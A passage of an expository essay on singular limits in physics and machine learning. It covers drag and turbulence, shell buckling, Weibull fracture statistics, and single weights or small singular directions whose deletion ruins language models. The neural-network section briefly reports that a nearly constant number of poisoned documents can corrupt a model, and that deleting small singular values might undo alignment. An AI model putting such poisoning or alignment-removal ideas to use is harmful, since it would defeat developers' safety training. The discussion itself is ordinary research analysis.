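In 1752, Jean le Rond d'Alembert proved that a fluid without viscosity exerts no drag on a body moving through it at constant speed. This follows from conservation of energy. The flow he considered is smooth and travels with the body unchanged, so the fluid's kinetic energy stays constant, and without viscosity none of it turns into heat. Pushing the body therefore takes no power, and since power is drag times speed, the drag must be zero. Real bodies meet substantial drag even in fluids of very low viscosity, a contradiction known as d'Alembert's paradox.

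The higher the Reynolds number, Re, the less viscosity matters. Re is speed times size divided by the kinematic viscosity, which is viscosity over density. If lengths and speeds are measured in units of that size and speed, viscosity enters the equations of motion only through a term with the coefficient 1/Re. *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues, 2024) gives an Re of about 2 × 10⁸ for the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so the viscous term has a coefficient of about 4 × 10⁻⁹. Thermal noise is weaker still, though it may limit how far ahead anyone can predict the flow.

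Drag does not vanish as this coefficient goes to zero. Experimenters in the 1920s measured the drag on a circular disk facing the flow at Reynolds numbers up to about 5 million. The drag coefficient is the drag divided by ρU²A/2, where ρ is the fluid's density, U the speed and A the disk's area. It stayed essentially constant over a 10,000-fold range of Reynolds numbers, as Eyink and Goldenfeld (2025) recount in *Beyond chaos*.

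The energy spent against drag ends up as heat in the turbulent wake. In 1935 G. I. Taylor proposed that turbulence dissipates energy at a rate

ε = C U³/L

per unit mass, where U is now the typical velocity fluctuation and L the size of the largest eddies. These eddies carry an energy of about U² per unit mass and pass it on to smaller eddies in a time of about L/U, whatever the viscosity. The heating rate is also viscosity times the square of the velocity gradients. If the gradients stayed the same as viscosity fell, C would fall as 1/Re.

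Pearson, Yousef and colleagues, in *The "zeroth law" of turbulence*, measured C in simulations of a box of stirred fluid. They report a Reynolds number based on a smaller length, the Taylor scale, which grows roughly as the square root of Re. Converted to Re, their results are:

| Re (approximate) | Measured C | C if it fell as 1/Re from the first value |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 88 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
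| 290 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 750 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 1,500 | 0.47 | 0.03 |

They also found C near 0.5 in wind-tunnel turbulence behind disks, plates, grids and a golf ball, at Re up to about 50,000. Larger simulations cited in *Energy transfer and dissipation in forced isotropic turbulence* (2014) gave values between 0.449 and 0.470 as Re rose from about 600 to 30,000. According to *Onset criteria for freely decaying isotropic turbulence* (2018), K. R. Sreenivasan had already concluded from a survey of experiments that C becomes constant in turbulence behind grids above a Taylor-scale Reynolds number of about 50.

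Whether C reaches a constant in a box without walls is now in doubt. In *Whither the Zeroth Law of Turbulence?*, Iyer, Drivas and colleagues (2025) measured how the cube of the velocity difference between two points grows with the distance between them. If it grows faster than the distance, a mathematical bound forces C towards zero. Their exponent extrapolates to 1.066, so C would have to fall at least as fast as Re^(−0.049), and in their simulations it fell at about that rate. However, the exponent's uncertainty is 0.069, so the exponent could be 1 and C could be constant. *Efficiency of turbulence* (2025) fits other simulations with a constant limit. Even if C does fall at this rate, Re would have to rise by a factor of more than 10²⁰ to reduce it tenfold, so a calculation without viscosity would still be badly wrong for any real flow.

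### Boundary layers and the order of limits

In 1904, Ludwig Prandtl explained how such a small viscous term can affect the flow. Fluid touching a solid surface sticks to it, so the speed must rise from zero to U within a thin layer. The fluid takes a time of about L/U to pass a body of length L, and in that time viscosity spreads the wall's slowing effect about L/√Re into the fluid. For a body one metre long at an Re of a million, this boundary layer is about a millimetre thick. The velocity changes so steeply inside it that the viscous term is as large as the others, however large Re is. Removing the viscous term removes the highest derivative from the equation, so the solution can no longer satisfy the condition that fluid sticks to the wall.

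Friction in the boundary layer contributes a drag coefficient that falls as 1/√Re, as long as the layer flows smoothly. But behind a blunt body, the slowed fluid near the surface cannot keep moving against the rising pressure, so it leaves the surface and forms a broad, low-pressure wake. The pressure difference between front and back produces a drag of order ρU²A, which hardly depends on viscosity.

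Quan and Eyink (2025), in *Weak-Strong Uniqueness and the d'Alembert Paradox*, consider a disk set abruptly in motion. D'Alembert's flow solves the fluid equations without viscosity and stays smooth for all time, yet simulations at high Reynolds number show no obvious tendency to approach it. Quan and Eyink think this is probably because those equations also have rougher solutions with the same starting flow, and the viscous flow approaches one that loses energy as viscosity goes to zero.

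Eyink (2024), in *Onsager's "Ideal Turbulence" Theory*, shows by coarse-graining how energy loss can persist when viscosity disappears from the equations. Average the velocity over regions of size ℓ. The averaged velocity has bounded gradients, so at any fixed ℓ its viscous term vanishes as viscosity goes to zero. Energy still leaves these scales because large eddies do work on smaller ones. Suppose velocity differences across a distance ℓ vary as ℓⁿ. The gradients at that scale then vary as ℓ^(n−1) and the stress from smaller eddies as ℓ^(2n), so the energy transfer varies at most as

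ℓ^(n−1) × ℓ^(2n) = ℓ^(3n−1).

In a smooth flow n is 1, and the transfer vanishes as ℓ goes to zero. With n = 1/3 the transfer can be the same at every scale. Lars Onsager concluded in 1949 that a flow can keep losing energy in this limit only if it becomes at least that rough somewhere. If the flow does keep losing energy, the loss stays finite when viscosity goes to zero first and ℓ afterwards, whereas setting viscosity to zero from the start and assuming a smooth flow gives no loss.

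Smooth walls weaken the effect. Johann Nikuradse found in 1932 that in smooth pipes the friction factor, a dimensionless measure of the pressure needed to drive the flow, falls as Re^(−1/4). It falls much more slowly than the 1/Re decline in laminar flow, but it still tends to zero. A year later he glued sand grains to the walls, and at high Re the friction factor levelled off at a value that varied as (r/D)^(1/3), where r is the grain size and D the pipe's diameter. Eyink notes that in the eighteenth century Antoine de Chézy had already attributed seasonal changes of drag in Parisian canals to algae and moss on the walls.

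Eyink and Goldenfeld describe how Goldenfeld joined the two laws for pipes into one, by analogy with a critical point. Both follow if

f = Re^(−1/4) G(z), with z = (r/D) Re^(3/4),

where f is the friction factor and the function G is constant for small z and grows as z^(1/3) for large z. The smallest eddies have a size of about D Re^(−3/4), so z compares the grains with those eddies. Any roughness, however slight, eventually exceeds the eddy size as Re rises, and a formula that assumes perfectly smooth walls then underestimates the friction. Nikuradse's data for different grain sizes fall close to one curve when plotted this way. Nobody has repeated his rough-pipe measurements in three dimensions, so this support comes mainly from a single set of experiments.

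### Thin shells with slight dents

A drinks can is a thin cylindrical shell. If one presses on its ends, a perfect cylinder of radius R and wall thickness t shortens evenly until the stress in its wall reaches

σ = E t / (R √(3(1 − p²))) ≈ 0.6 E t/R,

and then it buckles. Here E is the stiffness of the material and p, about 0.3 for metals, measures how much the material bulges sideways under compression. For an aluminium can with a radius of 33 millimetres and a wall 0.1 millimetres thick, the formula gives about 130 megapascals. The can should support about 270 kilograms.

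Real cylinders buckle at loads much lower than the classical value, and the thinnest have failed at about a fifth of it. Engineers call the ratio of the actual load to the classical one the knockdown factor. The classical calculation assumes a perfect shape, and in 1945 Warner Koiter showed how strongly the predicted load depends on that assumption.

Let λ be the load divided by the classical load, a the depth of the growing buckle, and s the depth of an initial dent of the same shape, with both depths measured in wall thicknesses. With all numerical coefficients set to 1, the balance of forces is

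(1 − λ)a − a² = λs.

The first term is the shell's remaining stiffness against buckling, which vanishes at the classical load. The second expresses the loss of stiffness as the buckle deepens, and the right-hand side is the push that the load exerts on the initial dent. The left-hand side can never exceed (1 − λ)²/4, its value at a = (1 − λ)/2. Once λs is larger than this, no balance is possible and the shell collapses. The buckling load therefore satisfies (1 − λ)² = 4λs, and for small dents the loss of strength is

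1 − λ ≈ 2 s^(1/2).

If inward and outward buckles are equivalent, a³ replaces a², and the same calculation gives a loss of about 1.9 s^(2/3).

A dent 1 per cent as deep as the wall is thick, which on the can is one micrometre, gives λ = 0.82 in the square-root case, an 18 per cent loss of strength, and λ = 0.92 in the other case, an 8 per cent loss. If strength fell linearly with dent depth, the expected loss would be around 1 per cent. Real shells have other coefficients, so the percentages are only illustrative, but the powers do not depend on the coefficients. In the square-root case, making the dent a hundred times shallower reduces the loss only about tenfold, to 2 per cent.

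Experimenters can now make shells with known defects. *Probabilistic buckling of imperfect hemispherical shells containing a distribution of defects* (2022) describes experiments on hemispheres with a single, precisely shaped dimple at the pole. As the dimple became deeper, the knockdown factor fell rapidly, then levelled off at a depth of about one wall thickness. Koiter's power laws can therefore hold only for shallow dimples. Calculations using the dimple's detailed shape predicted the strength accurately, which suggests that much of the scatter in older tests came from unmeasured imperfections.

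The buckling strength of a shell with many dents depends mostly on the worst one. *The most severe imperfection governs the buckling strength of pressurized multi-defect hemispherical shells* (2024) removed defects from hemispheres in order of severity and found that the deepest determined the buckling pressure and that removing it made the shell stronger. Nearby dents can also interact and raise or lower the strength. *Defect-Defect Interactions in the Buckling of Imperfect Spherical Shells* (2023) reports that randomly distributed dent depths lead to a Weibull distribution of strengths, which also describes materials that break at their worst flaw.

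Designers usually don't know the dents in advance, so they multiply the classical load by a cautious knockdown factor. NASA's 1968 guideline for compressed cylinders, SP-8007, sets it near the lower edge of the test results:

knockdown factor = 1 − 0.901(1 − e^(−√(R/t)/16)).

This gives 0.39 for the can and 0.22 for a cylinder whose radius is a thousand times its wall thickness. Such a rule leaves well-made shells heavier than they need to be. *Nondestructive Prediction of the Buckling Load of Imperfect Shells* (2020) instead proposes predicting the strength of an individual shell without breaking it or mapping its imperfections.

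### Which cases are strictly dangerously irrelevant

The clock term and the random-field model's temperature both meet the full definition of a dangerously irrelevant variable. Each shrinks under the renormalization group near an identified fixed point, and setting it to zero makes some observable diverge.

Viscosity is nearly a dangerously irrelevant variable. With the roughness n = 1/3, eddies of size ℓ have a Reynolds number proportional to ℓ^(4/3), so the viscous term shrinks under coarse-graining much as an irrelevant variable does. Eyink and Goldenfeld compare it to the spacing of atoms in a magnet, which is tiny but necessary for the observed exponents. But they count the scaling exponents of real turbulence among the hard open problems, so viscosity has no well-established eigenvalue like those of the clock term. The singularity is also different, because where C tends to a constant,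 dissipation approaches a finite value as viscosity vanishes instead of diverging, and this value differs from the one for a smooth flow with no viscosity. The roughness of a pipe wall is not irrelevant, because its effect grows with Re.

Shell buckling resembles the magnet and fluid cases only in having a singular limit. The depth of a dent relative to the wall's thickness does not shrink under any coarse-graining, and Koiter's exponents come from how an equilibrium disappears at a critical load. A sufficiently perfect cylinder would also carry nearly the full load that classical theory predicts, whereas lowering the viscosity has never brought the drag on a disk anywhere near the zero d'Alembert predicted.

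## Neural networks: can a negligible component be dangerously irrelevant?

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers could delete 30 to 50 per cent of a large language model's weights, without retraining it, before its performance collapsed. Yet deleting one particular weight out of seven billion can reduce a model's output to gibberish. Such a weight looks like a counterpart of the dangerously irrelevant coupling in a magnet, but being small and having a large effect is not enough to make it one.

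### What a counterpart needs

A true counterpart of a dangerously irrelevant variable in a neural network needs a defined scale and a coarse-graining step that leads from each scale to the next. The component's size u has to shrink under that step, and some observable must still depend on the component as u goes to zero. Let D be the change in the observable caused by deleting the component, and suppose D varies as uᵃ from scale to scale. If a is positive, the deletion becomes harmless and the component is irrelevant in the ordinary way. If a is zero, the effect persists however small the component becomes, as drag does in fluids of low viscosity. If a is negative, the effect grows, as the relative error does in the five-dimensional magnet.

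Deleting one component from one model gives a single value of D at a single value of u, which is not enough to calculate a. In most networks, the logits are also continuous functions of the weights, so gradually reducing one weight to zero in a fixed network changes the logits gradually. As in magnets, a true singularity could appear only in a limit, such as the limit of ever larger networks.

### The proposal to renormalize networks

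Greenspan and colleagues want to supply the missing scale and coarse-graining. Their field is interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. They distinguish the coarse-graining a network performs implicitly as it trains or runs from the explicit kind a researcher imposes, for example by pruning neurons or dropping weak directions. The explicit kind should stop at the finest detail the network has learned.

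They suggest several scales. A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise step by step, so the noise level orders the image's features from coarse to fine. They consider this one of the clearest cases. In a language model, the scale could be the length of text, since the topic changes slowly and the grammar quickly, or the strength of the patterns in the activations. These scales need not agree, and how to relate them is an open problem, as is how to rescale. In physics, units help determine how to rescale after each step, but the quantities in a network have no units, and Greenspan and colleagues say the principles to use instead are unknown. Without a rescaling rule, one cannot say whether a component shrinks.

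The property they most want is separation of scales. Let c stand for the coarse variables that one keeps and v for the discarded detail. For a chosen observable O, the condition is

|O(c, v) − O(c, v′)| ≤ ε

for any two versions v and v′ of the detail, including rare and adversarial ones. If someone proved this for an observable that tracks deception, say, then no change confined to the discarded detail could alter it by more than ε. Greenspan and colleagues think that a probabilistic version is within reach and would ideally like a strict one.

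A dangerously irrelevant variable would violate this bound, and they list it as one possible reason a scheme might fail. The others are a wrong choice of scale, a badly placed cutoff and a mistaken notion of relevance. In all four cases, discarding small components would do serious harm, so that harm alone cannot identify a dangerously irrelevant variable.

They also concede that networks may have no fixed points. Coarse-graining a network indefinitely would probably leave only noise, so they propose stopping at the scale where one measures its behaviour. The strict definition of dangerous irrelevance refers to a fixed point, so for networks "irrelevant" would have to mean that a component shrinks steadily over a measured range.

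The programme already works in one idealized case. A sufficiently wide network can behave like a fit to a fixed set of patterns, each with a strength λ. Given N examples with noise of variance σ², it cannot learn patterns whose λ is far below σ²/N. Greenspan and colleagues describe a calculation by Jessica Howard and others that removes these patterns step by step and finds that they change the effective noise, so they can be dropped safely only if σ² is corrected. To a first approximation, the new variance is σ² plus the sum of the removed λ. With 100 examples and σ² = 0.1, a pattern with λ = 0.00001 is a hundred times too weak to learn, but 10,000 such patterns together double the noise variance.

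Critics object that many different mechanisms can produce the same coarse behaviour, so a coarse description may not reveal which one a network uses. Proponents reply that they do not intend to run the RG backwards, from coarse behaviour to mechanism. Critics also object that attention, which lets each token draw directly on distant ones, mixes information from many scales, whereas block spins work well because interactions are mostly local. Proponents reply that long-range interactions only require a different kind of RG, and that networks have no natural measure of distance anyway. This is a fair answer, but it leaves the scale undefined. Finally, critics expect large networks to pass through many transitions in training, with no single one separating good from bad behaviour, and expect some important changes to involve no transition at all.

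Researchers disagree even about the direction of the flow. One view is that successive layers coarse-grain, discarding whatever does not affect the answer. Proponents accept this but add that the layers can equally be described as refining their features. Until they settle on a scale, the same component could count as shrinking or growing.

### When a coarse description deserves trust

Machine learning can find coarse variables, and Freeborn (2026), in *Certifying Learned Variables*, asks when physicists should trust them. Good prediction is not enough, because a classifier can do well at telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background and then fail on a wolf photographed indoors. Freeborn requires the variable's relation to the large-scale behaviour to survive every change that ought not to matter. Certifying a variable requires evidence that it does, and one must specify the range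 of such changes independently of the tests the variable has passed. Otherwise one could explain away any failure by declaring afterwards that the change did matter.

In 2018 Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel trained a network on the two-dimensional Ising model to compress each block of spins into one variable that carried as much information as possible about distant spins. The network learned the majority rule, which gives a block the sign of most of its spins. Repeating the compression gave a correlation-length exponent of 1.0 ± 0.15, close to the exact value of 1. For this model, RG theory specifies which changes should not matter, such as a different lattice geometry. A separate theoretical result explains why this training objective favours the variables with the longest-ranged correlations.

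Freeborn's other example is softness, a weighted sum of measurements of a particle's surroundings in a liquid that is turning into glass. About 90 per cent of the particles about to move have positive softness. But physicists have no agreed theory of glasses that specifies which changes should preserve this relation, so Freeborn counts softness as uncertified, though not necessarily wrong.

Freeborn writes about physical systems, but the same demand applies to neural networks. Anyone who calls part of a network negligible should say in advance for which inputs, and after what further training, they expect it to be negligible. As far as we currently know, network components are in much the same position as softness.

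### Single weights that ruin a model

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported the most extreme case in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. They set one of Llama-7B's roughly seven billion weights to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70 to 35 per cent, which is close to guessing. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, rose from 5.67 to 1,211. A perplexity of 6 corresponds to choosing evenly among six tokens. As a control, they deleted 7,000 other unusually large weights, some larger than this one. Accuracy fell only to 69 per cent, and perplexity rose to 6.08.

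The super weight lies in an early layer and multiplies an activation that is already large, producing an enormous one. Skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged, carry this activation through the rest of the network. Deleting the weight reduces the activation by 75 per cent. Restoring the activation by hand recovers only about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways. Deleting the weight also makes common words and punctuation more probable in the model's output. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81 per cent, while the damaged model's most probable next word is "the", at 9 per cent.

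A super weight is therefore small only as a share of the model's billions of weights. Its value is unusually large, and its product with the activation dominates one of the layer's outputs. The coupling in the magnet, by contrast, becomes small in value.

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the deletion in five models at positions Yu and colleagues had identified. The ARC-Easy test gives four possible answers to each question, so guessing scores 25 per cent.

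| Model | Weights deleted | Perplexity | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

The two OLMo models come closest to a test of scale. Deleting two weights from each removes a share of the parameters about five times smaller in the larger model. Perplexity rises by a similar factor in both, about 3,700 and 4,400, but the loss of accuracy falls from 34 points in the smaller model to 13 in the larger. The exponent a would therefore differ between perplexity and accuracy, and two model sizes are too few to establish it for either. Yu and colleagues also list four super weights for OLMo-7B, so deleting two may have left part of the mechanism intact.

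Subramanian and colleagues deleted two of the largest weights in five further models, found no effect, and concluded that the phenomenon is not universal. This test is weak because the original method finds super weights by looking for spikes in the activations, not by size, so they may have deleted the wrong weights. A company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), offers better evidence for the same conclusion. Wesel looked for activation spikes in several mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. All of them had spikes, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when Wesel deleted the weights responsible.

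A weight's importance also depends on what one does to it. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only between 100 and 8,192 positions that they classed as super weights, OLMo-1B's accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Training 4,096 random positions in the same layers raised its accuracy from 60.7 to 64.2 per cent, though they tried this only once.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, looked for critical weights with a different measure. They gave each weight θ the score

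−θ ∂ℓ/∂θ,

where ℓ is the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error. Deleting about 1,500 of the highest- or lowest-scoring weights from a Llama model with three billion, or one weight in two million, reduced its score to nearly zero on most of their tests. Choosing as many weights by size alone, or by gradient alone, did far less damage. Models with 4 and 12 billion weights also collapsed after losing at most two weights per million.

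To first order, the score equals the change in loss from deleting the weight. The model collapsed after the weights with the most negative scores were deleted, although by this estimate its loss should have fallen. The damage presumably comes from higher-order terms, which describe large changes and how weights act together. A measure can therefore be accurate for small changes to a model and still fail to predict the effect of a deletion.

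### Directions with small singular values

Deleting hand-picked weights is hardly coarse-graining, but truncating a matrix is. One can write any weight matrix W as a sum of terms,

W = Σ sᵢ pᵢ qᵢᵀ.

Each term takes the part of the input along a direction qᵢ, multiplies it by a singular value sᵢ and outputs the result along pᵢ. Keeping only the terms with the largest singular values gives the closest matrix with that number of terms, and the squared error is the sum of the dropped sᵢ².

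A small error in the matrix can still cause a large error in its output. For an input x, dropping term i removes a contribution of sᵢ(qᵢ·x). A direction with a singular value of 0.1 and an activation of 50 contributes 5, while one with a singular value of 2 and an activation of 1 contributes 2.

In *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024), Staats, Thamm and Rosenow found that networks do use some of these directions. The singular values of a large random matrix fall within a known range, and training pushes some of a network's singular values past either end of that range. In several kinds of matrix, the directions at both ends line up with the main patterns of variation in the activations. To test whether these directions matter, the researchers sorted the singular values of Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million weights, into tenths by size and deleted one tenth at a time from all matrices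 of one type. Deleting the largest tenth always did serious harm. In the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, deleting the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than deleting tenths from the middle.

In BERT, an older language model, the effect of deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values depended on whether it was done before or after fine-tuning. When Staats and colleagues deleted them first and then fine-tuned the model, training it further on yes-or-no questions, its accuracy stayed within the variation across five runs. When they fine-tuned first and deleted afterwards, accuracy fell sharply. A researcher who had tested only the first order might have declared these directions negligible and been proved wrong by further training, which is the kind of failure Freeborn's criterion guards against. However, the comparison is not quite even, because fine-tuning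 after the deletion could also repair the damage. Staats and colleagues suggest that deleting small singular values might undo a model's alignment, its training to behave as its developers intend, but they did not test this.

By contrast, Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that deleting small singular values from carefully chosen matrices improved some models' answers. Staats and colleagues attribute the conflict to fine-tuning, which Sharma's group did not do. *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance* (2026) finds no agreement among such studies on what large and small singular values each do.

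The last matrix of a language model, the unembedding, converts activations into logits. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) discusses an experiment by Nicola Cancedda on the 5 per cent of this matrix's directions with the smallest singular values. Deleting these directions from the activations of the final layers raised the loss more than deleting the same number of random directions. But in another study the paper cites, removing the smallest 5 to 15 per cent of singular values left task accuracy largely unchanged.

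Both results can hold, because many models divide the final activations by their overall length before the unembedding. Let A be the length of the part that affects the logits, and B the length of the part along directions with singular values near zero. Every logit is proportional to 1/√(A² + B²). Deleting the second part before the division multiplies every logit by √(1 + B²/A²), which is 1.41 if A and B are equal. A logit margin of 2 becomes 2.8, and the odds of the top token against the runner-up rise from 7 to 17. The top token stays the same, so greedy decoding is just as accurate, but the model becomes more confident, and excess confidence raises the loss.

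This effect remains finite even when the singular values are exactly zero, so it seems to meet the requirement on the observable. But the deleted activations are not small, since B is as large as A. Setting the tiny singular values to zero while leaving the activations alone hardly changes the logits. The singular values are irrelevant in the ordinary way, and they are the wrong measure of what these directions do.

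### The missing scaling experiment

Directions with small singular values, super weights, and the weights that Datta and colleagues found show only that size is a poor measure of relevance. Nobody has followed any of them through repeated coarse-graining. One result on training data does involve a change of scale. As models and datasets grow, a nearly constant number of poisoned documents is enough to corrupt a model, so the effect does not vanish as the documents' share of the data shrinks. But this suggests that the variable to track is the number of documents, which does not shrink.

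A better test would be to train one family of models by the same recipe at many sizes. Before seeing results, the researchers would choose an observable, a rule for selecting the component and a measure u of its size. One reasonable u is the component's share of the mean squared output of its layer on ordinary text, though a super weight might not count as small by this measure. At each size, they would delete the component and, as a control, random components with the same u. If u falls tenfold from each model to the next and damage is proportional to u, a 30-point loss in accuracy becomes 3 points and then 0.3. A loss that stays near 30 points while the control's loss fades would be strong evidence that the effect does not vanish as u shrinks.

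The range of u would have to be wide, because an effect that vanishes slowly looks constant over a narrow range. Turbulent dissipation may be such an effect. If a is 0.1, a hundredfold fall in u reduces the damage by only 37 per cent.

Making a model larger is still not coarse-graining it. Coarse-graining would mean compressing a single trained model in equal steps, for example by halving the number of directions kept in every matrix, and rescaling the activations by a fixed rule after each step. If u then fell by the same factor each time, that factor would give the component an RG eigenvalue. Deleting the component after each step would show whether its effect shrank too.

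## Fracture and the statistics of the weakest flaw

Around 1500, Leonardo da Vinci hung a basket from an iron wire and let fine sand run into it until the wire broke. He then tested wires half and a quarter as long and found that the shorter ones carried more. Length would make no difference in a uniform wire, because every cross-section bears the same load. Edme Mariotte later attributed the effect to "the inequality of matter", as Chouzouris and Dias recount in *Disentangling Lengthscales in Disordered Fracture* (2026). One bad spot is enough to break a wire, and a longer wire is more likely to contain one.

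Strength depends on an extreme value, while stiffness is an average. Every part of a loaded solid stretches a little and contributes to the stiffness, so differences between regions mostly cancel in a large sample. Sarkar, Biswas and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics*, contrast this with breaking, which depends on the worst defect in the whole solid.

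Mäkinen, Taloni and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic softening and fracture in randomly perforated solids*, measured stiffness and strength in the same acrylic sheets. They used a laser to cut random patterns of holes 0.2 millimetres wide into 88 sheets, then pulled them apart, along with eight intact ones. Among sheets with the same density of holes, stiffness followed a Gaussian distribution, but strength followed a weakest-link law of the kind derived below. According to the fitted law, holes that removed 1 per cent of the area reduced the typical strength from about 33 to 16 megapascals.

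Stiffness also fell by about a fifth at that density, whereas the standard averaging theory for round holes predicts a fall of only 3 per cent. Mäkinen and colleagues attribute the difference to ragged edges and merged holes, which behave more like cracks. An average property such as stiffness can thus depend strongly on the shape of the flaws, but all the flaws contribute to it.

### Griffith's criterion

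In 1921 Alan Griffith worked out when a crack will grow. Take a thin plate of stiffness E under a tensile stress σ, with a crack of length 2a running across the direction of the pull. The crack relaxes the material around it, which releases an elastic energy of πσ²a²/E per unit thickness. It also has two faces, which cost 4aγ, where γ is the energy needed to create a unit area of surface. The net cost of the crack is

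4aγ − πσ²a²/E.

The first term dominates for a short crack, so lengthening it costs energy and it stays put. Once a exceeds 2Eγ/(πσ²), any further growth releases more energy than it uses, and the crack runs. A crack of half-length a therefore starts to run at the stress

σ_c = (2Eγ/(πa))^(1/2).

For window glass, E is about 70 gigapascals and γ, as inferred from fracture tests, is about 4 joules per square metre. A crack with a half-length a of 10 micrometres spreads at a stress of about 130 megapascals, and one with a half-length of a millimetre at about 13. Suppose a square metre of glass contains one crack with a half-length of a millimetre, and every other crack has a half-length of 10 micrometres or less. The long crack reduces the strength tenfold but the stiffness by only about six parts in a million, which is 2πa² divided by the area of the plate.

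### From flaw sizes to the Weibull law

The weakest-link hypothesis is that a system fails as soon as its weakest part does. Frederick Peirce applied it to cotton yarn in 1926, and Waloddi Weibull turned it into a general theory of strength in 1939. *A Bayesian Weakest-Link Framework for Joint Estimation of Material Strength* (2026) lists timber, ceramics and glass among the materials engineers have since applied it to.

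To get from cracks to a law for strength, one needs to know how common long cracks are. Suppose that a volume V contains on average (V/V₀)(a₀/a)ⁿ cracks with a half-length greater than a, where V₀ and a₀ are constants. At stress σ, the cracks that run are those longer than Griffith's limit, which varies as 1/σ². Putting that limit in place of a shows that their average number is

(V/V₀)(σ/σ₀)ᵏ, with k = 2n,

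where σ₀ collects the constants. If the cracks are scattered independently, the chance that a sample contains none of these is the exponential of minus their average number. The probability that the sample survives is therefore

S(σ) = exp(−(V/V₀)(σ/σ₀)ᵏ).

This is the Weibull law, and k is the Weibull modulus. It has the same form as the law derived earlier for the smallest of N random numbers. Bertalan, Shekhawat and colleagues (2014) set out this derivation in *Fracture strength* and stress its two assumptions, that the cracks do not affect one another and that the first one to run breaks the sample. The exponent n describes how the number of cracks longer than a given length falls with that length. The probability density of crack lengths falls one power faster, so using its exponent in place of n would make k too large by 2.

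The characteristic strength is the stress that 37 per cent of samples survive. It varies as V^(−1/k), where V is the sample's volume and k is the Weibull modulus. *Fracture of disordered and stochastic lattice materials* (2025) gives a modulus near 10 for many engineering ceramics. With k = 10, a thousandfold increase in volume divides the strength by 1,000^(1/10), or about 2. At low stress, the probability of failure is approximately (stress / characteristic strength)^10, so it is one in a million when the stress is 10^(−0.6), or about a quarter, of the characteristic strength.

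| Weibull modulus k | Standard deviation of strength, as a share of the mean | Strength left after a thousandfold increase in volume | Stress at which one sample in a million fails, as a share of the characteristic strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36% | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 25% | 6% |
| 10 | 12% | 50% | 25% |
| 20 | 6% | 71% | 50% |
| 30 | 4% | 79% | 63% |

Bertalan and colleagues give typical moduli of 2 to 4 for biological materials such as mother-of-pearl, 5 to 20 for ceramics and more than 30 for metals. A metal part therefore loses little strength as its size increases, which is one reason engineers can often treat a metal's strength as fixed.

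When the stress varies from place to place, one replaces the volume by an integral of (σ/σ₀)ᵏ over the body. With k = 10, material at half the highest stress counts for only a thousandth of its volume. A rectangular bar bent between two grips then behaves like a bar of 1/22 its volume under uniform tension, so it appears 36 per cent stronger than it would in uniform tension. The exponent also magnifies errors, so a calculation that underestimates the stress by 10 per cent underestimates the expected number of dangerous cracks by a factor of almost 3. *A Bayesian Weakest-Link Framework* warns of this sensitivity and proposes inferring the stress pattern and the strength together, from the loads and places at which samples broke.

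### Coarse-graining by the weakest quarter

Weakest-link scaling can be written as an RG step, as Manzato, Shekhawat and colleagues did in *Fracture strength of disordered media* (2011). Divide a square sheet of side L into four squares of side L/2. If the sheet survives a stress whenever all four quarters do, and the quarters are independent, then

S_L(σ) = [S_{L/2}(σ)]⁴,

where S_L(σ) is the probability that a sheet of side L survives. Rescaling then stretches or shifts the stress axis.

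The Weibull law exp(−σᵏ) is a fixed point, like the law for the smallest of N numbers, but with a rescaling factor of 4^(1/k) instead of 2^(1/k). The Gumbel law exp(−e^σ) is also a fixed point, because its fourth power is exp(−4e^σ) and shifting the stress axis by ln 4 removes the 4. It is the limit of the Weibull laws for large k, since (1 + σ/k)ᵏ tends to e^σ. The remaining extreme-value distribution, the Fréchet law, would require a tail of large negative strengths, so it has no use here. The Gumbel law also gives negative strengths some probability, but this is harmless if the probability is small enough. Manzato and colleagues compare this to using a Gaussian for exam marks, which also cannot be negative.

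The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a crack disturbs the stress far from it and so the four quarters of a real sheet influence one another. Manzato and colleagues tested the step on the random fuse model, a lattice of electrical fuses in which current stands for stress and voltage for stretching. They removed between 5 and 35 per cent of the fuses at random, leaving gaps that act as cracks, and applied a voltage across the lattice. A fuse burned out when its current exceeded a fixed threshold. After each failure they recalculated every current before looking for the next, and they continued until no current could cross the lattice. Each burnt fuse changes the currents throughout the lattice, so the model includes long-range interactions.

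The simulations typically used 100,000 random networks at each size, from 16 to 1,024 fuses a side. For networks with at least 32 fuses a side, the fourth power of the survival curve almost perfectly matched the curve for a network twice as wide. The influence of distant cracks was expected to cause an error that falls as 1/L², but this error was too small to detect. In long rectangular samples, the errors were larger and fell roughly as 1/L. The long-range forces are therefore irrelevant in the ordinary sense, at least in this model.

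### A slow approach to the Gumbel law

The networks did not follow a Weibull law, because randomly removed fuses rarely form long cracks. The chance that a given site has a crack wider than w falls exponentially, as e^(−w/w₀), so the widest crack among N = L² sites has a width of about w₀ ln N. The stress at its tip is proportional to the square root of its width. Typical strength therefore falls as

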